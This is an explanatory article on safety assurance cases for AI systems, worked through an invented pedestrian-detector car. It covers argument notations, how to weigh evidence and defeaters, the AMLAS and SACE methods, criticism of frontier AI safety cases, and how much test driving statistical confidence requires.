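# Intermediate evidence artefacts in safety assurance cases for AI systems

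## Assurance cases and the artefacts between raw data and a safety claim

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a critical property in a stated context. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. Nuclear operators, railways and defence suppliers have written such cases for decades, and developers of automated vehicles and of large AI models now write them too. The evidence in a case is rarely raw data. To argue that a car is acceptably safe, for example, analysts first turn sensor logs into artefacts such as test summaries or failure rate estimates, and they have to choose how to produce each one.

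*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. The regulator sets the safety goal, and the developer, who knows the technology better, decides how to meet it without waiting for new rules. There is less evidence that safety cases work than their wide use suggests. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that industries adopt them largely on face validity, and that a safety case can become mere paperwork. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan drew attention to this danger.

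### The parts of a case

ISO, the IEC and the IEEE maintain a common vocabulary in their 15026 series, the first part of which defines an assurance case as an auditable artefact that provides a "convincing and sound argument for a claim" from tangible evidence in a given context (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2025). "Sound" is meant in the logical sense: the conclusion follows from the premises, and every premise is true. Nobody can confirm this in advance, and a single false premise, even one undiscovered for years, would mean that the document had never been an assurance case. The UK's Defence Standard 00-56 requires only that the argument be "intended to justify" that the system is acceptably safe for a specific application and environment. This definition suits an assessor better because it leaves soundness for the assessor to check.

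In the 15026 vocabulary, a claim is a true-or-false statement that limits the value of a well-defined property and the uncertainty of that value, for a stated period and under stated conditions. ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022), the second part of the series, gives the example that a specific hazard has a probability below 10⁻³ of occurring in a year. Evidence is the data the argument refers to, including the results of tests, inspections, simulations and audits. Each item of evidence is a record with four entries: the artefact itself (which is all that a test report alone supplies), the scope in which it applies, its uncertainty, including the credibility of its source, and the assumptions attached to it.

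In an invented example, a car must brake for pedestrians. Its detector, a neural network trained on labelled camera images, finds them, and conventional software applies the brakes. The manufacturer wants to sell the car for use on town streets at up to 50 km/h, by day, in clear weather and in fog with a visibility of at least 100 metres. These limits are the car's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its makers designed it for. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) requires developers to specify an ODD from a hierarchical taxonomy of static and dynamic conditions. Thicker fog is outside this car's ODD, so the safety claim does not cover it.

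The case itself might run as follows.

- The top claim is that, within its ODD, the car is acceptably safe with respect to hitting pedestrians.
- The argument divides this claim according to what has to go right for the car to stop in time.
- One sub-claim is that the detector finds pedestrians in the car's path at 30 metres or more, with a miss rate below a stated limit. Another is that the car stops within 30 metres of a detection. A third is that the car notices when the fog grows too thick and stops driving itself.
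- The evidence consists of a test report on the detector, brake trials on a wet track and tests of the visibility sensor.
- The case assumes that nobody steps into the road less than 30 metres ahead.

The 30 metres are the car's stopping distance plus a margin. Stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act and *a* the deceleration. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 5 m/s² on a wet road, the car needs about 7 metres plus 19, which leaves a margin of about 4. The assumption at the end of the list is false on any street with parked cars, and a competent reviewer would send the case back. The manufacturer could make the car slow down beside parked vehicles, or it could add a claim about the collisions that no car could avoid. Either change would alter the argument but leave every test result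 the same.

ISO/IEC/IEEE list several sources of doubt in a case: the inference from sub-claims to claim, the scope and relevance of the context, and the relevance and trustworthiness of the evidence. Assurance uncertainty is this lack of knowledge about whether the argument is complete and valid, as distinct from the statistical uncertainty of a measurement. The manufacturer may know the detector's miss rate on its fog images to within a tenth of a percentage point and still not know whether those images resemble the fog customers will drive in.

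### Two notations

A case this small fits in a list, but larger ones need a diagram. Although the 15026 series prescribes no notation, two are common. Researchers at the University of York devised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering association, now maintains it. In SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a rectangle holds a claim, which GSN calls a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy, the reasoning that links a goal to its sub-goals. A circle holds a solution, which refers to an item of evidence and makes no claim of its own. Other shapes hold context, assumptions and justifications. No chain of support may lead from a goal back to itself.

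An assumption in GSN applies to the whole argument beneath the goal or strategy it is attached to. The false assumption about people stepping out would therefore affect every branch of the braking case if it were attached to the top goal. Readers can miss such an error in a tidy diagram as easily as they can spot it, and SCSC warn that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish that it is true.

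The safety consultancy Adelard developed the other notation, Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE). As Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* explains, it has only the three elements in its name, and authors may leave out the argument where readers will understand the step without it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a stricter form, in which every step is one of five "blocks":

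- decomposition splits a claim into parts;
- concretion gives a vague term a more precise definition;
- substitution moves from a claim about one object to a claim about an equivalent object;
- calculation or proof derives a value;
- evidence incorporation attaches evidence directly to a claim.

A side-claim records why the step is legitimate. In the braking case, replacing "acceptably safe" with a maximum collision rate is a concretion, and its side-claim would have to justify that rate.

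CAE is also used for general-purpose models. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out an argument that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities, uses CAE for its simpler visual syntax and adds defeaters, or reasons to doubt that the evidence supports a claim. Such cases depend heavily on substitution, which *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes as the step that converts "something measured" into "something useful". For example, a model's score on a set of hacking exercises is at best a stand-in for what a criminal could do with the model.

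### What counts as an intermediate artefact

An intermediate artefact is a product of analysis that stands between raw observations and a safety claim. The phrase is descriptive and does not come from a standard; in the 15026 vocabulary, most of these products would be evidence. The separate label is useful because each artefact is also a conclusion about the underlying data, and so adds its own assumptions to the case.

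| Artefact | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | A description of the car and its use, accident records, the analysts' experience | A list of ways the car could cause harm, with their severity and likelihood |
| ODD description | Design limits, road types, weather records | The conditions in which the safety claim applies |
| Causal model | Data and expert knowledge about how fog, image contrast and detection depend on one another | The predicted effect of deliberately changing one condition |
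| Simulation result | Scenarios, the detector software, models of camera, weather and brakes | The outcome of each scenario, such as "stopped" or "struck" |
| Test summary | Recorded images or drives, with the true positions of pedestrians | Counts and rates of misses, by distance and weather |
| Statistical estimate | Failure counts, the amount of exposure, a probability model | A failure rate and a measure of confidence in it |
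| Formal proof | A safety specification and a mathematical model of the car and its surroundings | A guarantee that the modelled car meets the specification |

The hazard analysis and the ODD description determine what everyone else measures, though they contain no measurements themselves. If the analysts overlook a hazard, nobody designs a test for it, and the test summary shows no gap. For a detector, the analysts must look above all for triggering conditions, which are circumstances in the environment that expose a weakness of the system and can lead to harm. FAME's *Triggering condition* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy for automated mobility, gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. Fog is a triggering condition for the invented car if it washes out the contrast between a grey coat and a grey street.

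A formal proof's guarantee is limited by its inputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes combining a safety specification, a model of the world and a verifier that checks the AI system against both. The resulting guarantee holds relative to the model, so if the model contains no ice, a proof that a car always stops within 30 metres does not apply to an icy road. Causal models also depend on what their builders include. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) builds such models of a system's environment, context and internal state to define when it can operate safely.

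### From camera frames to "acceptably safe in this ODD"

The sub-claim about the detector rests on a chain of these artefacts, and someone has to exercise judgement at every link.

1. People draw a box around each pedestrian in the recorded camera frames. They decide whether a child whose head shows above a parked car counts, and at what point a smear in the fog stops being a person.
2. Engineers run the detector on images that they kept out of its training and count the misses. They decide which misses matter. A single missed frame, from a camera that takes twenty a second, may do no harm, while twenty in a row could be fatal.
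3. From these counts the engineers estimate how often the detector will miss a pedestrian throughout an encounter on the road. This is a substitution, from stored images to future streets, and they must judge that the images are typical of the ODD. They must also judge how misses cluster. If the detector missed one frame in ten, each independently of the others, six misses in a row would have a probability of one in a million. In fog, the same poor contrast spoils every frame, and six in a row may be almost as likely as one.
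4. A simulation combines late and missed detections with speed, road grip and braking to give a collision rate per encounter. Its users judge that simulated fog degrades the camera image as real fog does.
5. Analysts weight the results for clear weather and fog by how often each occurs. They decide whose weather records to trust, and whether people cross the road as often in fog.
6. The manufacturer compares the final rate with a target and declares the car acceptably safe, or does not. ISO/IEC/IEEE define tolerable risk as the level that is accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". No measurement of the car can supply that number.

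The weighting in step 5 can change the overall miss rate considerably. Suppose that the detector misses a pedestrian altogether in one encounter out of 100,000 in clear weather and in one out of 1,000 in fog, and that 2% of encounters happen in fog. The overall miss rate is then 0.98 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.02 × 10⁻³, or about 3 in 100,000, and fog accounts for two thirds of the misses. If the true share of foggy encounters is 4%, the rate rises to about 5 in 100,000, although the detector and its test results have not changed.

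### Why a learned component puts more weight on these artefacts

With conventional software, an assessor can also gain confidence by tracing requirements to code. Engineers write a requirement, refine it into a design and implement the design in code, so a reviewer can follow each requirement to particular lines and ask what any remaining lines are for. Tests then confirm behaviour that the reviewer already has reason to expect.

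Nobody can review the detector in this way. The manufacturer intends the car to brake for any person in its path, but no engineer can write down what a person looks like in pixels. Engineers instead specify a set of labelled images, a measure of error for training to reduce, and a target miss rate. The car should brake for a man carrying a mattress, but the images may not include one. This gap between intended and specified behaviour exists in all engineering. It is wider and harder to see in machine learning because training produces a mass of numerical weights, and requirements can be traced only as far as the dataset, not to any particular weight.

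The usual principles of software assurance still apply to the detector, but they need different evidence. Safety requirements must address the hazards of the whole system, which for the detector means justifying a statistical target instead of a rule. The intent behind each requirement must be preserved when it is translated into technical detail, and this now depends on how images are chosen and labelled. Reviewers could establish that conventional code met its requirements by inspecting it, but for the detector they have to infer this from samples. They must also rule out unintended hazardous behaviour, which in an open street means searching for triggering conditions without a complete list of what the street may contain. Habli and colleagues therefore treat the justification of datasets, safety requirements and metrics as a key focus of the argument for a purpose-built model. They place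 that argument inside a case for the whole system, where monitoring or a second sensor can compensate for some of the detector's weaknesses.

Three safety standards for road vehicles differ in scope. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken camera cable. ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), covers hazards from insufficient specification or performance, as when a fault-free detector misses a pedestrian in fog. ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) covers insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in a vehicle's AI elements, with a focus on machine learning. ISO has listed it for revision since February 2026.

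General-purpose models lack even the boundary that an ODD provides. Habli and colleagues observe that the safety cases proposed for these models mostly examine capabilities in isolation from any specific place of use. Even if an evaluation score is accurate, the people who produced it would struggle to fill in the entry for scope.

Different teams also make these artefacts with different tools. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that perception models, simulators, runtime monitors and safety cases may embody different interpretations of uncertainty or operating limits. In the braking case, even the word "fog" can have different meanings. The people who label images may apply it to anything hazy, the simulator has a density setting, and meteorologists record fog when visibility falls below one kilometre. The manufacturer's claim, which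 concerns fog with a visibility of at least 100 metres, draws on all three.

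## How a piece of evidence comes to support a claim

The test report on the pedestrian detector contains counts from stored images, but the braking case needs a claim about future streets. Assurance 2.0, a method for building and assessing assurance cases, breaks the move from one to the other into separate steps. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed it in *Assurance 2.0*, partly because the steps in existing cases often only suggested their conclusions. They want sub-claims that, if true, guarantee the claim above them, so that "doubts have nowhere to hide". Their standard is "indefeasible" confidence rather than certainty. Developers meet it when they have searched for doubts and are confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision.

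### Measured claims and useful claims

A detector's recall is the share of real pedestrians it finds. Suppose the braking case needs a recall of at least 98% in fog. The engineers run the detector on 4,000 held-out fog images, each showing a different pedestrian at least 30 metres ahead. It finds 3,960 of them, which is a recall of 99%, or a miss rate of 1%.

The lowest step of the argument, evidence incorporation, supports a claim only about what the engineers measured, such as that this version of the software found 99% of the pedestrians labelled in these images, under a stated rule for matching the detector's boxes to the labels. Even for this claim, the engineers need records showing which version they ran, who drew the labels and that no test image had leaked into the training set. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, call the test results and supporting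 records together an evidence assembly, and they count a test campaign as evidence but not an individual test.

The case needs something more useful, namely that the detector will find at least 98% of pedestrians in the fog of its ODD. A substitution step connects this useful claim to the measured one, and some theory from outside the case has to justify the substitution. Here it is the theory of random sampling, which puts the error from using only 4,000 images at about 0.3 percentage points either way. That leaves a comfortable margin above 98%, but only if three side-claims are true:

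- the images are a fair sample of the fog and the pedestrians in the ODD;
- the labels include everyone who was there;
- the cars on sale have the same camera and software as the test vehicle.

Each side-claim needs its own evidence, or the case must list it as an assumption. Justifying the side-claims is most of the work in the evidential step, since nobody is likely to dispute that 3,960 divided by 4,000 is 99%.

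Bloomfield and Rushby show what can go wrong with an example from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force asked a group of statisticians where to add armour to its aircraft. The planes that came back had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. Because the counts came only from planes that had survived, the measured claim should have been that the fuselage can take the most damage, so Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where there were no holes.

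The recall figure may have the same flaw. Labellers can box only the pedestrians they can see, so the counts omit anyone the fog hides from both the labeller and the detector. The accurate measured claim is therefore that the detector found 99% of the pedestrians *visible to a human in the image*. If the labellers overlooked another 100 people and the detector missed them all, the true recall was 3,960 out of 4,100, or 96.6%, which is below what the case needs. The engineers could check by staging trials in which every pedestrian carries a positioning receiver. They would have no reason to do so if the case had gone directly from the test report to the useful claim.

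### Weight of evidence

An assessor who accepts the side-claims still has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough. A natural measure is *P*(*C* | *E*), the probability that the claim *C* is true given the evidence *E*. It is a subjective probability, a number for somebody's degree of belief. The difficulty is that it may be high because the assessor believed the claim already, in which case the evidence has done little to justify it. Assurance 2.0 therefore borrows confirmation measures from philosophy, which compare belief before and after the evidence. In 1921 John Maynard Keynes proposed the logarithm of the ratio of the later belief to the earlier one:

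Keynes measure = log [*P*(*C* | *E*) / *P*(*C*)]

Ellery Eells's version, from 1982, subtracts the earlier belief from the later one:

Eells measure = *P*(*C* | *E*) − *P*(*C*)

Both are positive when the evidence raises belief in the claim, zero when it is irrelevant and negative when it counts against the claim.

Suppose that an engineer is already 95% sure that the detector meets its fog requirement, because earlier versions did. A colleague brings the results of another test in clear weather, which the detector passed. A detector that is good in fog would pass such a test with a probability of 0.99, and one that is poor in fog with a probability of 0.80, since performance in sunshine has little to do with fog. By Bayes' rule the engineer's belief should now be

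0.95 × 0.99 / (0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.80) ≈ 0.959.

The test has added almost nothing to the engineer's confidence, nearly all of which still comes from the earlier versions. The Keynes measure, using base-10 logarithms, is 0.004, and the Eells measure is 0.009. A reviewer who saw only the 95.9% might well sign off the claim.

A staged trial in real fog would be more informative. Suppose a good detector has a 0.9 probability of passing it and a poor one has a 0.1 probability. A pass would raise the engineer's belief to 99.4%, yet the Keynes and Eells measures would still be only 0.020 and 0.044, because a belief that starts at 95% can rise by at most five percentage points. A measure that I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing avoids this problem. It is log [*P*(*E* | *C*) / *P*(*E* | not *C*)], which depends only on how well the evidence separates a true claim from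 a false one.

| Belief before | Evidence | Belief after | Keynes | Eells | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Clear-weather test | 0.959 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | Fog trial | 0.994 | 0.020 | 0.044 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | Clear-weather test | 0.553 | 0.044 | 0.053 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | Fog trial | 0.900 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

Bloomfield and Rushby work out the change in the last row, from neutral to confident, and call a Keynes score of 0.26 "rather lukewarm". They would then ask for one of the other measures. The fog trial discriminates well by Good's measure, because a pass is nine times as likely from a good detector as from a poor one.

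All these probabilities are invented, and real assessors would have to guess at theirs. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and are content with verbal judgements, on a scale from "certain" to "very surprised", or with thinking informally about the relationships. Asking for more than one judgement also gives a check on consistency. By Bayes' rule the Keynes measure equals log [*P*(*E* | *C*) / *P*(*E*)], so an assessor whose answers produce two different values has made a mistake somewhere. The question behind Good's measure, whether a bad detector would have passed this test anyway, is probably more useful than any of the scores. The same reasoning favours diverse evidence, since a second pass in clear weather is to be expected after the first and so adds little support.

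### Defeaters

Defeaters, or reasons for doubt, differ in what they attack. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim false. If customers' cars started to log misses in 5% of foggy encounters, that would be a reason to doubt the recall claim, however careful the test was. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, though the claim may still be true. An example would be finding that the engineers recorded every fog image through a freshly cleaned lens. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) follows a stricter scheme that also includes undermining defeaters, which are reasons to think the evidence itself unreliable. The labels would be unreliable if the labellers had started from the detector's own boxes and corrected only the obvious mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby use "undercutting"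 for any inadequacy in the evidence. The finer distinction is useful because the remedies differ. The manufacturer would have to change the car or weaken the claim in response to the customers' logs, collect new images to fix the lens problem, and relabel the existing images if the labels were biased.

Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle, the means by which testers judge whether an outcome is correct. For the detector, the labels are the oracle. In their example, the developers validated the oracle extensively against the previous version of the system, but the requirements have since changed a little. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the validation has no value as evidence unless more is known about the changes. This seems slightly harsh, because the validation at least rules out an oracle that never worked. Still, the same doubt arises whenever a manufacturer retrains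 a detector and reuses the old test results.

In Assurance 2.0, anyone who suspects a problem attaches a doubt to the relevant part of the argument, and the affected claim counts as unsupported until someone has investigated. Investigation turns the doubt into a defeater with its own argument and evidence. If the defeater proves correct, the developers must repair the case, and perhaps the system, or record it as a residual doubt that they judge insignificant. If it proves mistaken, they can keep it as commentary for later reviewers with the same worry. A correct defeater normally makes a claim unsupported, not false. The clean lenses mean that recall in fog is unknown, not that it is low. Even if the recall claim were false, the car might still be safe because a radar also finds pedestrians, so the claim above it would be unsupported rather than false.

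Both diagram notations can show such objections. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* puts undercutting defeaters into the CAE structure as sources of doubt and handles rebutting defeaters with negated sub-claims. GSN gained a "dialectic" extension in 2021. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) connects the extension with Charles Haddon-Cave's criticism of biased safety cases. Haddon-Cave led the review of the Nimrod accident. In the extension, a dashed line with an open arrowhead marks a challenge, and a cross over an element or a line marks it as defeated. A challenge may come from a goal, as a counter-argument, or from a solution, as counter-evidence. It may point at any element, at the line between two elements, or at another challenge. An author can therefore use the customers' logs to challenge the recall claim, the biased labels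 to challenge the test report, and the clean lenses to challenge the line that joins the report to the claim.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, likewise includes counter-arguments in its safety case. One counter-argument to a low crash rate would be that the cars had driven mostly on easy streets. The company also has a separate process, called a Case Credibility Assessment, for judging whether the case should be believed. Including counter-arguments in the case gives the assessors specific objections to test, so they don't have to think of them all themselves.

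Recording defeaters can also become an empty exercise, in which a team looks diligent by raising trivial doubts and then dismissing them. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and proposes a standard record for each defeater, with the reason for including or dismissing it, the assumptions behind that judgement and the severity of the possible effect. The record matters most when a defeater is dismissed. If the manufacturer dismisses the lens problem because a washer cleans the camera every few minutes, a later change of washer should reopen the question, but that will happen only if someone recorded the assumption.

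### Burton's four categories of evidence

Confirmation measures help an assessor weigh evidence but do not specify what a developer should collect. Simon Burton set this out for learned components in *A Causal Model of Safety Assurance for Machine Learning* (2022). In his model, training leaves the component with insufficiencies, such as a weakness on low-contrast images. A triggering condition such as fog turns an insufficiency into an error, and the error leads to harm if nothing else in the car corrects it. Burton distinguishes four categories of evidence, which bear on different parts of this causal chain.

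- Confirmation of residual failure rates is a direct measurement of how often the component fails. The recall test belongs here.
- Evaluation of the propensity for insufficiencies is a search for the weaknesses behind the failures. Engineers might lower the contrast of an image step by step and note where the detector begins to lose people.
- Evaluation of design-time controls examines whether the precautions taken during development worked. If the engineers added fog images to the training set, they would compare the misses before and after.
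- Evaluation of operation-time controls examines whether the running car copes with the errors that remain, for example by stopping when its visibility sensor reports thick fog.

Failure rates support the claim most directly, because they concern the same quantity. They also explain the least. A recall of 99% doesn't show why the detector missed the other 1%, or whether the same fault would occur more often on other streets. A contrast experiment could supply that explanation. If the detector missed people only at contrasts lower than the ODD's fog ever produces, the manufacturer would have less reason to worry about an unrepresentative set of test images. But the case would need a further argument to connect the contrast threshold to a miss rate. Evidence about controls needs a comparison, and even if the fog images halved the number of misses, too many may remain.

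### What AMLAS and SACE require at each stage

Two methods from the University of York specify when developers should produce such artefacts and how the artefacts enter the argument. The first, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS, 2021), covers a single learned component from the moment designers give it a safety requirement to its installation in the system. At each of its six stages, developers fill in a ready-made GSN argument pattern with the artefacts they have just produced.

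| AMLAS stage | Main artefacts for the argument | For the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Safety assurance scoping | Descriptions of the system, its environment and the component, with the safety requirements allocated to it | Find pedestrians at 30 metres or more, in clear weather and permitted fog |
| Safety requirements | Requirements in machine-learning terms, with validation results | A recall of at least 98% in fog |
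| Data management | Data requirements and their justification, three datasets, a log of how the team made them, validation results | Reasons for choosing these roads, fog densities and lens conditions |
| Model learning | The trained model, a development log, internal test results | Why the engineers preferred this network to others |
| Model verification | Verification results and log | The 3,960 detections out of 4,000 |
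| Model deployment | A log of erroneous behaviour, integration test results | How the braking software handles a pedestrian who vanishes for several frames |

Developers train the model on one of the three datasets and use another for their own tests while they improve it. The third, the verification data, is kept from them so that they cannot tune the detector to it, even by accident.

AMLAS also has a clear place for most of the side-claims in the recall argument. The manufacturer must explain in the justification of the data requirements why its images are a fair sample of the ODD, and the validation results for the data should show whether the labels are complete. An assessor who finds the verification results in order but no justification for the data knows immediately which step of the argument has no support.

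Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE, 2022) applies the same approach to the whole vehicle. It has eight stages, which start with developers describing the operating context and the scenarios in which the system could cause harm. They use these to work out a concept of safe operation, then safety requirements and a design that meets them. The remaining stages cover hazardous failures, operation outside the intended context and verification. For the invented car, SACE would produce the requirement to detect pedestrians at 30 metres, which is an input to AMLAS, and an argument about what the car does when fog reduces visibility below 100 metres.

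Neither method sets a minimum standard for the evidence. A developer can fill every slot in the AMLAS patterns with poor artefacts, and the diagram will look the same as if they were good. An assessor can use the patterns to see which artefacts should exist, but must still judge how good they are.

### The 2026 criticism of frontier AI safety cases

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have no equivalent of AMLAS that they all follow. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) contend that the safety cases proposed for these models share the name of an established practice but omit most of what it involves. All three work at York, and Habli helped write both AMLAS and SACE, so they have long experience of the established methods and a stake in them. The writers who brought safety cases to frontier AI justified them by their record in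 industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The paper's main argument is that this record is a reason to adopt safety cases only if developers also adopt the methods that produced it.

Feakins and colleagues find several artefacts missing or underdeveloped.

- A consistent hazard analysis would identify the possible sources of harm before anyone argues that they are under control. One influential framework considers only catastrophes, with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The critics ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when it crosses that threshold.
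- A hazard log would track each hazard and the action that the developer has assigned to it.
- Derived safety requirements would turn general obligations into specific ones for the model. Feakins and colleagues concede that other industries derive theirs from standards that frontier AI does not yet have.
- Records of residual risk would show what danger remains after each precaution, and who accepted it. In Britain the accepted test is whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, which allows the responsible person to stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.
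- Through-life evidence would cover decisions made before, during and after training. The critics object that existing proposals concentrate on the moment of deployment and argue that a model is safe because tests have found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft, they point out, are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, and not because they do not crash when tested.

Some of the critics' other objections are less persuasive. They complain that *Safety case template for frontier AI* rests the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks directly on evidence, with no argument in between. CAE permits this where the step is obvious. Assurance 2.0 gives a better reason for the complaint, because "no risk" is a useful claim of the most ambitious kind and the template doesn't show how to reach it from anything measured. The critics also dislike a proposal to write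 a separate safety case for pretraining, because they think assessors should judge the case as a whole. But GSN has a notation for dividing a case into modules with declared interfaces, so division alone is hardly a departure from established practice.

Feakins and colleagues offer their own GSN example. Its top goal is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and the argument beneath it covers two hazardous events: deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developers' aims) and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, they cite controls during development, during deployment and after deployment. The structure includes the development decisions that they find missing elsewhere, but its evidence comes from published research on techniques such as filtering dangerous material out of training data. A paper showing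 that filtering worked on one model does not support a measured claim about another. The example shows where artefacts should go, but a developer would have to replace nearly all of the ones it cites.

The best reply to this critique is that established methods depend on conditions that these models do not meet. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty, though not in response to the critique. Classical cases assume that engineers design a system to a specification, can list its hazards systematically and can fix the configuration they have assured. Developers of general-purpose models discover many capabilities only after training. Evaluators often lack a settled right answer and can show only that a model is no worse than some existing system, which may never have been certified. A supplier may also change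 a model without telling the companies that build products on it. If hazards emerge only through testing, evaluations at the end of development have to carry more weight than they do for an aircraft, and a case that concentrates on them is not simply careless. The field has also made some use of established methods. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies Assurance 2.0 to a cyber case, includes a checklist of defeaters, and recommends that people outside the developer search for more.

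This reply works against any demand for a complete list of hazards, or for requirements that engineers can trace to individual parts of the model, but it is much weaker against the request for logs and records. Even if a model is unpredictable, its developer can log a hazard on the day an evaluator discovers it, record what it removed from the training data and why, and name the person who accepted the remaining risk. Lee and colleagues themselves want developers to update safety cases continually as risk assessments, tests and monitoring produce new findings. A hazard log would give those findings a place in the case, and the less developers can foresee, the more entries they will need to add after training.

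## What test results support, and for how long

Car developers and frontier model developers both present tests in which nothing went wrong as evidence of safety. The strength of that evidence depends on how much they tested and on whether the tests still resemble real use. If the harm is a collision and the test is ordinary driving, a short calculation gives the amount of testing needed.

### How far a car must drive

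Suppose the manufacturer of the braking car has to show that the car hits a pedestrian no more than once in 3.85 million km. Such a limit can come from traffic statistics. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through an example from ISO 21448 in which an emergency braking system might brake for no reason and cause a rear-end collision. The example divides the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. Where the statistics are uncertain, it uses the values that give the stricter limit.

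If collisions happen independently of one another and at a constant rate *R* per kilometre, the number in *T* kilometres follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of having none is

*P*(no collisions) = e^(−*RT*).

The manufacturer wants a test that a car worse than the limit *A* would rarely pass. A car exactly at the limit gets through *T* kilometres without a collision with probability e^(−*AT*), and a worse car does so less often. Keeping this probability at or below a chosen value α requires

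*T* ≥ −ln(α) / *A*.

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is 2.996. After *T* kilometres without a collision, the 95% upper bound on the collision rate is about 3/*T* per kilometre. The invented car needs to drive 2.996 × 3.85 million km, or about 11.5 million km, without a collision. Rounding 2.996 up to 3 gives 11.55 million km, which is sometimes rounded to 11.6 million.

A hundred test cars that each drove 500 km a day would need nearly eight months. Deaths are much rarer than collisions, at about 1.2 per 100 million vehicle miles on American roads, so the same fleet would need 22 years without a death to show that it was no worse. Raising the confidence level requires comparatively little extra driving. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) derives the same formula by treating each kilometre as a separate trial, and finds that the factor of 3 rises only to about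 9 when α falls from 5% to 0.01%.

If the plan allows for one collision, the car has to drive further. The probability of at most one collision is e^(−*AT*)(1 + *AT*), which falls to 0.05 when *AT* is 4.74, so the car has to drive about 18.3 million km. A good car is more likely to pass the longer tests, as the last two columns show.

| Collisions allowed | Distance needed | Chance that a car twice as safe as the limit passes | Chance that a car ten times as safe passes |
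|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.5 million km | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 18.3 million km | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 24.2 million km | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 40.5 million km | 57% | over 99% |

The manufacturer must choose a row before the test begins. If it planned for no collisions, had one and then drove on to 18.3 million km, a car exactly at the limit would have two chances to pass, which would raise its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%. In the ordinary test, a collision means a new test, usually of a modified car. Sequential tests, which Abraham Wald devised, let engineers look at the results as they arrive. But Betschinske and colleagues calculate that, at 99% confidence, Wald's test can accept a car after less driving than the collision-free test only if its designers tolerate at least about a 92% chance of failing a car that is good enough.

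A pass at 95% confidence means that a car at or beyond the limit would have passed at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the car is 95% likely to meet the limit. Calculating the probability that this car is safe also requires a prior belief, as in Bayesian methods.

Manufacturers can shorten the drive by splitting the collision rate into two parts. The rate is the frequency with which people step into the car's path multiplied by the probability of a collision in each such encounter. If the manufacturer shows with 97.5% confidence that people step into the car's path at most once per 1,000 km, the limit becomes one collision in 3,850 encounters. About 14,200 encounters without a collision would establish that limit, also with 97.5% confidence. The two error probabilities add up to 5%, so the overall confidence is at least 95%. Engineers could stage the encounters on a test track,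 but they would then have to argue that people on a test track are like people in a street.

### When the kilometres count for less

The Poisson formula depends on the collision rate staying constant during and after the test. That rate can change if, for example, electric scooters appear in a city where the test cars met none, or a camera lens gets scratched. Betschinske and colleagues note that old driving data can lose relevance because of such changes. The problem is worse for a learned detector because nobody can list all the street features that affect its performance, so nobody knows which changes matter.

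Independence is a strong assumption because every car in the fleet runs the same software. If the detector confuses a pedestrian with a particular advertising pillar, all hundred cars will make that mistake at that pillar and nowhere else. In the extreme case, the fleet drives the same 230,000 km of road fifty times and the detector reacts in the same way each time. The fleet has then driven 11.5 million km, but the test contains only 230,000 km of independent exposure, which would support a limit of one collision in 77,000 km. Real driving falls somewhere between this case and full independence, since traffic and light differ from day to day. If a manufacturer reports only the total distance, the assessor cannot tell how much of the exposure was independent.

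The routes must also be representative of the ODD. With the miss rates from the braking case, a summer campaign that had fog in only 0.5% of encounters, instead of the usual 2%, would give a miss rate half the true one. Accurate counting and more summer testing would not correct this.

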